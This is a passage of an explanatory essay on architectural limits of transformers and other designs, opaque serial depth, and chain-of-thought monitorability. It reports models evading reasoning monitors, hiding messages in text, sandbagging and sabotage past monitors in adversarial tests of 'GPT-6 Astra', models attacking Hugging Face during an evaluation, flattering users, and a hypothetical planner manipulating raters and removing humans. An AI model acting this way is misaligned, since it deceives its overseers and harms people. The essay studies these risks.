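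A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds. Complexity theorists use the name TC⁰ for the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The gates in these circuits can count how many of their inputs are on, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a power of the input's length. Circuits for NC¹, a second class, use only simple two-input gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does in the pairing method. Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so if a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, the two classes would be the same. Nearly everyone in the field believes that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

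William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, if its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. So if the conjecture is right, every such transformer gets some long list of swaps wrong, whatever its weights.

This prediction is much firmer than any in the previous sections, but it doesn't specify how long the list has to be before a model fails. In principle, 60 layers are enough to run the pairing method on any list that anyone will ever write. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a model could be right about most long lists. It also requires at least five cups. With four or fewer, one can break the rearrangements down into stages that amount to counting, which fixed-depth circuits can do, so the theorem does not cover the street game with three cups.

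### The same task in a recurrent network

Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that the limit has less to do with attention than with hardware. Developers can afford to train very large models only by spreading the work over many processors, which requires a design with few steps that must run in sequence. They therefore expected any massively scaled model, transformer or not, to face similar restrictions. This prediction is nearly independent of architecture, but it rests on a premise about what people can afford to train.

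State-space models looked like a possible exception. Their fixed-size memory sounds ideal for following cups. At each token, the memory h changes by the rule

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where x is the new input and A and B are tables of numbers. In S4, an early design, A is the same at every step. In Mamba, a popular successor, A depends on the input but can only scale each number in the memory separately. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that a fixed-depth circuit can do the work of either one. Repeated scalings give the same result in any order, which makes them easy to combine all at once, but swaps in a different order generally give a different arrangement. An ordinary recurrent network also applies a nonlinear function, such as keeping only the sign of each number, at every update. This makes it slow to train on parallel hardware,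 but one layer is enough to follow the cups through a list of any length.

| System | What theory predicts for long lists of swaps |
|---|---|
| Transformer that answers at once | Fails on some lists unless it gets more layers as lists grow |
| Transformer that writes the new order after each swap | Can succeed at any length |
| S4 or Mamba that answers at once | Fails in the same way as the transformer |
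| Nonlinear recurrent network | Can succeed at any length with one layer, without writing anything |

The failures in the table depend on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Merrill and colleagues also trained the designs that answer without writing out intermediate steps and recorded how many layers each needed to get 90% of test sequences right. The recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and the transformers usually needed the most. The same three also needed more layers for longer sequences on a task that fixed-depth circuits can solve, so either they can't represent the solution or training doesn't find it. In both cases, their actual limit is tighter than the theorem's.

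How a question is worded can matter as much as the model's design. Tracking a chess game from a list of start and end squares is as hard as tracking the five cups, but the usual notation, which also names the piece, may make it easier.

The label "state-space model" has since become a poor guide to whether a model can follow swaps. Swapping two numbers leaves their sum unchanged but reverses the sign of their difference, so a memory must be able to reverse signs to represent a swap. Standard versions of Mamba can't, and according to *M²RNN* (2026) they therefore can't tell whether someone has flipped a light switch an odd or even number of times. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes newer designs, such as DeltaNet, that can follow swaps if their developers allow sign reversals, and that still train in parallel. Their small memories make them worse at recalling earlier text. In *DeltaProduct* (2025),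 each update multiplies several simple reflections, and four are enough to track five cups in one layer.

A design that can represent a solution may still fail to learn it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports tests in which models trained on sequences of 128 rearrangements had to handle sequences of 512. With five objects, Mamba-3 was right 1.0% of the time, while guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. None of the designs tested did well.

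### What written steps add

A transformer can escape its limit by doing what a person with a notepad would do. It writes CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the work for one line never grows, and a thousand swaps take about a thousand lines. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing, where n is the length of the input:

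| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems solvable with a memory of about log n bits |
| About n | Any task that a machine with a fixed set of states can do, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which the amount of reasoning in the second row helps, so a few words of reasoning about a long list probably add nothing. The results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard architecture, and they show only that suitable weights exist. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on how much it writes can imitate any computer program.

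### Why hard planning should be legible

Inside a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. It can return to the bottom of the network only as a token. So if a model completes a task that takes more sequential steps than its layers can perform, some of the intermediate results must have passed through the text. If the words mean what they seem to mean, a person who reads them can follow part of the reasoning.

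*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, puts this as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this claim to planning. Finding the best plan in the kind of environment that the theorems about power and world models assume is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size can find such a plan. So a transformer that outputs a plan immediately has presumably memorised it, approximated it or been given an easy case.

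This is more useful than Yudkowsky's claim that a strong plan requires a search, because it also tells you where to look for the search. It holds under three conditions:

- The task must really need many steps in sequence. A plan that the model can piece together from familiar fragments does not.
- Text must be the only route by which a long calculation can continue.
- The words must keep their ordinary meaning.

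The last condition depends on training. A model first learns to predict human text, so it learns to use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever reasoning leads to right answers, readable or not, and enough of it could lead the model to use words differently from people. Transformers can also in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no reader could detect them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that deliberate training would eventually teach a model to do this.

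The evidence so far fits the prediction fairly well. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues tested models on tasks they could do only by reasoning in writing, and found that the models struggled to get past a monitor that read their reasoning. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the models' chains of thought were among the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Such an attack takes many steps, and the models evidently wrote out much of their planning.

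### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified the second condition as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculation that a system can complete without passing through anything a person can read. They break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs and count the operations along the longest unreadable path. Adding four numbers takes two steps, for example, because one can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same outputs. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

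For Gemma 3 27B, a transformer from Google with 27 billion weights, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a bound of 4,490, so depth grows far more slowly than size. It can even fall as size increases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic calculator on a "mixture of experts" model, in which each token uses only some of the weights. It has 91 billion weights, but the calculator gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

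Other designs behave very differently as the reasoning gets longer:

| Design | What the longest unreadable path grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | Layers × logarithm of the number of tokens |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Layers + number of tokens |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | Layers × number of reasoning steps, and slightly faster |
| Any model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit |

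A thousand steps of vector reasoning in a network like Gemma 3 27B could reach a depth of about 11.7 million. DeltaNet's depth stays near the figure in the first row, because one can combine its updates in pairs. It can follow the five cups silently even though it can't do long serial reasoning that way, so a design's success on the cups is weak evidence about whether it could hide a complicated plan.

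All of this depends on what counts as readable. Diffusion language models, for example, refine many positions of a text at once over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Google's DiffusionGemma has 1.1 times the opaque depth of the matching transformer if people can read what passes between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter rule for which tokens count as readable. The model must have first learned to produce the token by imitating media that people understand, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat tokens as some other kind of data. Training also must not adjust the tokens by passing error signals back through them, as it does with hidden layers.

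One can apply this rule to a design before anyone trains it, which few prediction methods in this field allow. Its limitation is that ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the result, so a model whose chain of thought had turned into gibberish would have the same depth as before. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and offer the measure as a complement to tests of whether people can follow the text.

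### Models that reason in vectors

A developer can invalidate the prediction by letting the model feed vectors, the lists of numbers inside the network, back into its input. In 2024, Hao and colleagues built COCONUT, which uses its last hidden state as the next input in place of a word. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) keeps the words but combines each one with the top layer's output from the previous step. Such a model could track the five cups entirely in its vectors, with one update per token, whatever it was writing. Sheffield and colleagues find scaled-up versions of this design especially worrying because the hidden chain of computation can run through the whole text.

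Looped transformers are a milder case. They send each token through the same block of layers several times before producing a word. A model with 40 layers that runs the middle 20 three times does 80 layers' worth of sequential work per token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from a collaboration led from ByteDance, introduces a family of these models. The theorem about the cups still applies if the number of loops is fixed, because the depth is then fixed too, but not if the developers let the number of loops rise with the difficulty of the task.

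At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The report alarmed several safety researchers. According to Kahn, many of them worried less about Astra than that other companies might copy the method and take it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. If so, Astra falls on the transformer side of the line Sheffield and colleagues draw. They found that depth has also grown slowly in models with published weights.

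Looping adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra layers do, and the model can still write out its reasoning. It may need to write out less of it, but the same is true of any larger model. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka pointed out that Kahn goes too far in his article when he explains looping as a process in which the final answer is the only readable output.

### Astra's chain of thought

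OpenAI said when it released Astra on 3 September 2026 that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from adversarial tests of this kind, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional.

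If the depth of the network has barely changed since GPT-4, depth can't explain much of the decline. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. But one OpenAI result does fit the theory. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought, and took this to mean that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Doing badly on purpose is such a task, since a model can pick a wrong answer without a long calculation.

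Models can also now do much more within the depth they have. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how long a task can be, in the time a person needs, before a model that writes no reasoning fails half the time. It estimates 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a plausible range from under a minute to about an hour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts Astra between 8 minutes and an hour on the same tasks.

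The estimate for Astra is uncertain because it scored nearly perfectly on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This cut the central estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. One commenter saw no good reason to assume zeros and concluded only that the figure was probably above 8 minutes.

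Without writing anything before its answer, Astra answered every question that required following a chain of up to ten lookups, and it scored 55% on one set of abstract puzzles, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5. It still solved only 31% of Sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen, a similar game with arithmetic. People solve both by long chains of elimination, so a limit on serial steps would explain the low scores. But Astra also did badly on crosswords, which suggests that this limit isn't the only obstacle.

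In another test, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they give the network 500 more positions at which its layers can work in parallel. Text can therefore improve a model's answers without showing readers how it reached them.

### Where the method breaks

An engineer who knows only that a tool is a transformer of a certain depth can infer that it can't do some long calculations without writing them down. That doesn't tell her whether it will attempt them, whether it would succeed, or whether all worrying behaviour requires a long calculation. A chatbot can tell a user that his business plan is excellent without any hidden planning, because users tend to rate such answers highly. If the bridge program proposed taking stone from the hill that protects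 the village, its chain of thought might be readable and never mention the village.

The limit also applies only to the network, not to the whole system that people use. A transformer with a tool that runs code can answer the question about the cups by writing a program of a few lines. The computer then carries out a million swaps, none of which appears in the chain of thought, though a reader can inspect the program. If the scaffold saves the model's notes as text, the opaque depth stays the same, but if it saves vectors for the model to reload later, the depth has no limit. Veedrac's story likewise relied on a short script to supply what each call to a model lacks. To predict a tool's behaviour from the transformer's limits, one therefore has to know what the surrounding software stores and runs.

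## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the rest fixed

Researchers can test whether a behaviour comes from the transformer by training a second model that differs only in its architecture. The umbrella neurons were an experiment of this kind on paper. Doing the same with language models takes far more work, because researchers have to train every design from scratch. Comparing finished products is easy, but we learn little from it, since two companies' chatbots differ in their training text, size and user feedback as well as their architecture.

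### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Ideally both models have the same training text, vocabulary, objective, number of weights and computing budget, but in practice developers can't match all of these at once. For example, a layer with a fixed-size memory may need more weights than the attention layer it replaces. Developers then have to either accept a larger model or use fewer or narrower layers.

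Training settings that developers have spent years refining for transformers can also bias the comparison. A new architecture trained with those settings may do badly for reasons unrelated to its structure. Test prompts can introduce the same bias. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) noticed that one set of long-document tests used prompts that its makers had tuned for transformers. On one of these tests, small changes in wording caused their transformer's score to vary between 15.3 and 17.7, and that of a model with a mixed design to vary between 10.6 and 16.2.

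When each design has only one large training run, a half-point gap between designs might come from the random starting weights, but a 50-point gap almost certainly doesn't.

### Four models with 8 billion weights

Before 2024, controlled comparisons of transformers and state-space models had stayed below 3 billion weights. Waleffe and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a transformer, the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2, and a hybrid, each with a little over 8 billion weights. Of the hybrid's 56 layers, 24 were Mamba-2 layers, 28 were the small networks that process each position separately, and only 4 used attention. All of the designs had the same text and the same training settings. The researchers trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and then, leaving out the slow original Mamba, on 3.5 trillion. After the longer training, the models scored as follows:

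| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Find a planted fact in a long text, easiest version | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Find a planted fact among decoys, hardest version | 58.0 | 5.5 | 96.0 |

Architecture appears to matter little in the first row but much more in the last. In the first row, the hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tasks, but by an average of only 2.65 points, and the pure state-space model also came out slightly ahead of the transformer.

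The researchers also gave each model a list of invented names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. The transformer was almost always right with lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it had seen in training. After the shorter training, Mamba and Mamba-2 began making mistakes once the list passed about 500 tokens, and even after 3.5 trillion tokens of training, Mamba-2 could not handle lists longer than about 1,000. Mamba-2's wrong answers tended to have several correct digits in the right places, so a user would get a plausible number that was wrong.

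A low score does not always reflect a limit of this kind. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29% on MMLU with five worked examples, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the transformer scored 46%. When the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers, the gap shrank to about one point. Mamba-2 had the knowledge but had not yet learned to match it to a letter. With more training, the gap on the standard exam nearly closed too, but Mamba-2 still had trouble with the phone-book task.

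### What a fixed memory can hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved that some trouble of this sort is unavoidable. Suppose a model reads a string and must then write it out again, and everything it keeps from the string fits into b bits. Those bits can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. What the model writes depends only on the state it is in when it finishes reading, so it can write at most 2ᵇ different strings. If there are more possible strings than that, it must get some of them wrong. For strings of L symbols, drawn at random from an alphabet of D symbols:

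chance of a perfect copy ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

Each letter of a 26-letter alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, so a memory of 1,000 bits can hold any string of 212 letters. For 215 letters, the chance of a perfect copy is at most about 1 in 1,500, whatever the model's weights or training.

The proof's prediction applies to any system with a limited memory that can't look back at the text, whether it is a state-space model or a person. It doesn't apply to a transformer, which keeps its intermediate results for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues also showed theoretically how a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. At each step, it finds where the last few tokens it wrote occur in the original, then writes the token that follows them there.

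This method has a predictable weakness. If the same run of tokens occurs twice in the original, the method doesn't determine which occurrence to continue from. When the researchers trained transformers to copy and then inserted repeated runs into the test strings, accuracy began to fall only when the runs reached five tokens. The trained networks had evidently learned something close to this method.

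However, the bound doesn't predict the list length at which phone-book lookups start to fail. Based on the dimensions Waleffe and colleagues give, their Mamba-2 model has a memory of nearly 59 million numbers. A list of 1,000 tokens from its vocabulary contains at most about 18,000 bits, so the memory could hold the list thousands of times over, but the model still failed to recall it accurately. It fails because it has not learned to store the list exactly, and the bound doesn't account for learning. Jelassi and colleagues saw the same problem in a smaller experiment, where transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model needed.

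Small changes to a task can reverse the ranking. When Jelassi and colleagues put the search key before the text, the fixed-memory models could ignore everything except the match. They were perfectly accurate on texts much longer than any in their training, while some of the transformers did worse. NVIDIA's large models gained less from the same change. Mamba-2 did better when the prompt specified whose number to find before giving the list, but its accuracy still fell as the list grew.

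These results also show that knowing a model's training objective, and even how well the model meets it, can leave its performance on a specific task hard to predict. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same collection of text. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting that text. Yet on lists of 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million weights found more phone numbers than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Ordinary text seldom requires repeating a long random string, so a weakness at this barely raises the average penalty in training, even though it would be obvious to people who need a tool for that task.

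### Hybrids since 2024

In the NVIDIA comparison, four attention layers were enough to fix the state-space model's recall. The hybrid recalled entries perfectly from phone books of up to 5,500 tokens, although its training texts stopped at 4,096. It also did better than the transformer at following a chain of variables through a text of 16,000 tokens after seeing one worked example. The hybrid scored 83% and the transformer 7%, because on longer texts the transformer tended to copy the answer from the example.

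The Allen Institute for AI has since made a closer match at a similar size. Its Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion weights and follows the recipe of Olmo 3, an earlier transformer, except that three layers in every four use Gated DeltaNet, one of the newer designs with a fixed-size memory. It reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, this comparison is only "largely clean", since the developers changed a few settings along the way. They therefore also trained smaller models of each design, at seven sizes up to a billion weights, with everything but the architecture matched. They then fitted each design's penalty to a standard formula, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

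penalty = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Architecture made no detectable difference to the exponents α and β, which set how fast the penalty falls as developers add weights and text, but it did change B. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, so the hybrid needs only about 57% as much text to reach the same value of the last term. Someone who knew how transformers improve with scale could therefore have guessed the shape of the hybrid's curve but not its height.

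The researchers suspected that the hybrid learns faster because its memory can follow changes that a transformer can't, as in the puzzle with the five cups. One of their own tests counts against this. A memory that can't reverse signs was worse at following swaps, as expected, but hybrids with such a memory learned ordinary text about as well as the others. The hybrid does learn faster, but nobody has established why.

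Comparing the two models word by word supports the theory better. Theory suggested that attention would help most where the answer already appears earlier in the text, and a running memory where the model has to keep track of a situation. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, gave the finished 7-billion-weight models the same passages and recorded how much probability each assigned to every next token. The hybrid did better on most kinds of token. It gave the right token about 3.9% more probability on average for nouns, verbs and other content words, and about 2.4% more for grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost disappeared on repeated phrases. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had which role, while the transformer was better at closing brackets.

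So the direction of the differences could be predicted from the architecture, and most of the differences are tiny. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the two kinds of layer work together in hybrids, with the memory layers helping to work out what to look for and the attention layers then looking it up.

Larger differences appeared after further training. The developers put both Olmo models through nearly the same course of sample conversations and preferred answers, and tested them again:

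| Test after the last stage of training | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (assorted reasoning puzzles) | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of replies to instructions) | 43.3 | 56.3 |

This result is weak evidence that hybrids are bad at mathematics, because the developers had built this course around Olmo 3. The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply if they left certain software settings at their defaults, apparently because small rounding errors built up in its memory. A matched comparison measures the effect of changing only the architecture, but developers who adopt a new architecture will change other things too.

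### Whether different designs learn the same features

Two models can behave alike for different reasons, so some researchers compare their internals. If every capable design represented the world internally in the same way, findings about transformers would also apply to their successors.

One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a short list of active "features", many of which a person can name. A feature might be active whenever the text mentions a colour. *Towards Universality* (2024) appears to have been the first study to use this tool to measure how similar a transformer's features are to a Mamba model's. It also traced circuits, the chains of components that do a particular job, and found that Mamba's had a structure analogous to the transformer's, with some differences in detail. This is encouraging evidence that such findings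 transfer, but the two designs were trained on the same kind of task, and the phone-book results show how much can depend on the details.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it, models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, despite differences in architecture, in training data, and even in whether they work with words or images. *Representing Beauty* (2025) lists several later studies that support the hypothesis, including one in which researchers translated between different models' representations without any matched examples.

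The evidence depends on how one measures similarity. One method gives two models the same 1,000 captions and finds, for each caption, the ten others that each model represents most similarly to it. If the models have nothing in common, about 1% of these neighbours will match by chance. Other methods compare the whole arrangement of the 1,000 captions, including the distances between them.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) identifies two reasons large models can look alike when they aren't. Some similarity scores rise just because the models' internal lists of numbers are longer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. If the scores were independent noise, the best of the 144 would be about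 2.6 standard deviations above average and the best of the 2,304 about 3.5, so deeper models would seem to agree more.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's captions many times, recorded the scores that chance produced, and compared the real score with them. Most of the growing agreement about the overall arrangement disappeared. The models still tended to place the same items near each other, but at different distances. The researchers called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and described it as a refinement of the original.

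The correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over all layers can erase a real trend. They conclude that the question of global agreement is still open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of between 1.5 and 72 billion weights with untrained copies that had random weights. The untrained networks resembled one another more than the trained ones did. This is the most troubling result for anyone trying to predict a new design, because it means that part of the similarity between transformers must come from the architecture itself, and we have no reason to expect a different design to share that part. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

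*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also makes the philosophical objection that even if models do converge, they haven't necessarily converged on the one true structure of reality. They might all have learned the same accidental correlations. A forecaster doesn't need to settle this, since it would be enough to know that the next design will converge on the same representations. But much of its behaviour would still be uncertain, because two models can represent phone numbers in the same way when only one of them can recall a particular number it was given.

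### The reversal curse

Suppose a model learns from its training text that Marta Lindqvist wrote a novel called *The Glass Orchard*. It gives the title when asked which novel she wrote, but may be unable to name her when asked who wrote *The Glass Orchard*. This failure is called the reversal curse. It concerns only facts that a model learned in training, since a transformer with the sentence in its prompt can look back at it.

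For several years nearly every large language model was a transformer that learned to predict text from left to right, so nobody could tell from those models alone which half of the description was to blame. The objective suggests an answer. The penalty for the sentence is a sum of separate penalties, one for each piece:

−log P(Marta Lindqvist) − log P(wrote | Marta Lindqvist) − log P(*The Glass Orchard* | Marta Lindqvist wrote)

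The last term rewards the model for producing the title after seeing the name, but no term rewards the reverse, because the name always comes first. This calculation does not depend on attention. A state-space model trained from left to right has the same penalties, so one would expect it to have the same problem.

Masked diffusion models provide a test. During training, the software hides a random selection of words, and the model has to fill in the gaps from the words on both sides. The best-known large example, LLaDA, is built on a transformer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reversal curse is much weaker in these models.

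This rules out the simplest version of the claim that transformers can't reverse facts. But LLaDA differs from an ordinary chatbot in two respects, because it fills gaps and because every position can attend to the words after it as well as before. Other experiments separate the two by training an ordinary "decoder-only" transformer, in which each position sees only earlier ones, to reconstruct hidden words:

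| Model | What each position can see | Training | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Earlier words only | Predict the next word | Often fails |
| Decoder-only model with masking | Earlier words only | Reconstruct hidden words | Does better |
| Masked diffusion model, such as LLaDA | Words on both sides | Fill in hidden words | Fails much less often |

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared masking in a decoder-only model with ordinary masked training on four sets of reversal questions. The results depended on whether training ever made the model predict the name that comes first in the fact. For *The Glass Orchard*, this means hiding "Marta Lindqvist" and leaving the title visible.

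The architecture still plays a part. Gap-filling teaches the model to complete "___ wrote *The Glass Orchard*", but a reader is more likely to ask for the end of "*The Glass Orchard* was written by ___", where the gap is on the other side of the title. Jeon and colleagues point out that learning the first does not by itself explain success at the second. They studied a one-layer masked diffusion model and found a link in how a transformer handles word order. Position affects which words the model attends to, but not what it retrieves from them, so a connection between the title and the name learned in one order is partly available in the other. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a training step that improves the model's performance on the first sentence also slightly improves it on the second.

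The proof covers a very small network, and a design that stored word order differently might not benefit in the same way. So in the best current account of the curse, the left-to-right objective explains why the fact is missing in one direction, and the transformer's structure helps explain why filling gaps supplies it.

A model can answer questions about a fact in both directions without storing it as one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse and found little sign of a single record that served both directions. The evidence fitted two separate entries, one for each direction, which the two training methods had arranged differently. Someone who tested only the answers would overestimate how unified these models' knowledge is.

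### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Experiments like these are rare. People often rely instead on the easier argument that if all the leading models make the same mistake, any capable system would make it too.

Language models can agree closely even when they are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 of them on more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. If each model had picked a wrong answer at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models.

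*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A wrong option may be very tempting, or the official answer may be wrong, in which case every model that answers correctly is marked wrong in the same way. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' origins matter too. It measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement on correct answers. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between those with the same base architecture. It was also higher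 between more accurate models.

The last finding has two possible explanations. Accurate systems may have to resemble one another because the world and the exam allow few ways to be accurate. In that case, we should expect the next design to make the same mistakes. Or the most accurate models may resemble one another because the companies that build them use similar layers, train on the same internet text and copy each other's training methods. Adding more models to the comparison can't show which explanation is right, since almost every model anyone could add shares this background.

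A standard formula shows how little the extra models are worth. If N models have results with an average correlation of r, they carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the correlation between models were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, 37 models would provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. A thousand would provide as much as 2.0, and no number of models would provide more than 2. We could learn more from one trained model with a different architecture and a different objective than from the next hundred chatbots.

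The matched experiments avoid this problem, but so far they have mostly measured how well models predict text, recall it and pass exams. *Olmo Hybrid* says that it does not consider what the switch to a hybrid means for safety, so even its closely matched pair of models can't show whether a hybrid is more or less likely than a transformer to praise a user's bad business plan.

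## Predictions about designs that have not been built

A matched comparison needs two trained models, but people also make confident predictions about systems that nobody has trained. There are detailed predictions about four designs: a scaled-up version of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, an AI that learns the way a brain does, a planner with objectives written by its designers, and a predictor meant to have no goals. The predicted outcomes range from a steerable assistant to human extinction, and the forecasters reason quite differently.

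### MuZero with the whole world to play

MuZero learns games without being told the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second predicts how each possible move would change that list and what reward would follow. A third estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising. Before each move, the program uses these networks to look ahead along many sequences of moves, then plays the move the search ranks highest. MuZero is therefore built to plan, whereas it is debatable whether language models plan at all.

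In their 2021 conversation, Shah and Yudkowsky used this program to make the argument about dangerous plans more concrete. Yudkowsky asked Shah to suppose that something a lot like MuZero scaled. In this scenario, its developers train it on every video game, all available text and images, randomly generated puzzles, and simple tasks with robots and webcams. While they are still debating whether to let it trade shares, they keep finding ways to get better results with less computing power. Then the system starts talking to people and trying to manipulate them.

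Yudkowsky explained that the system would learn to plan from the games and learn about people from text they had written. Because some of its tasks would involve people, its plans would begin to take them into account. He compared this to Super Mario Brothers, in which any good player has to understand Goombas, the small creatures that walk into Mario's path. The player stomps on a Goomba because it is in the way, and Yudkowsky expected the scaled-up system to remove humans for the same reason. Once it had learned what a human is, it could do this without becoming any more hostile. He thought MuZero was dangerous in essentially the same way as AIXI, the ideal agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

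Shah accepted most of this if the system had a bad goal, but he asked what that goal would be and how the training had produced it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could have predicted humans just from knowing that natural selection rewards the spread of genes, and offered to make up some "weird false specifics". Shah complained that when he asked why the goal would be bad, the answers he got often described what a powerful planner would do if its goal were bad, which is circular.

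Yudkowsky later gave a reason that isn't circular. People make systematic mistakes when they rate an AI's behaviour. A system that learns exactly what produces high ratings will learn those mistakes, and if it tries manipulating the raters, it will find that manipulation works. It could therefore be dangerous even if it learned its training signal perfectly. But this argument applies to any system trained on human ratings that is clever enough to fool the raters, so it doesn't depend on MuZero's search.

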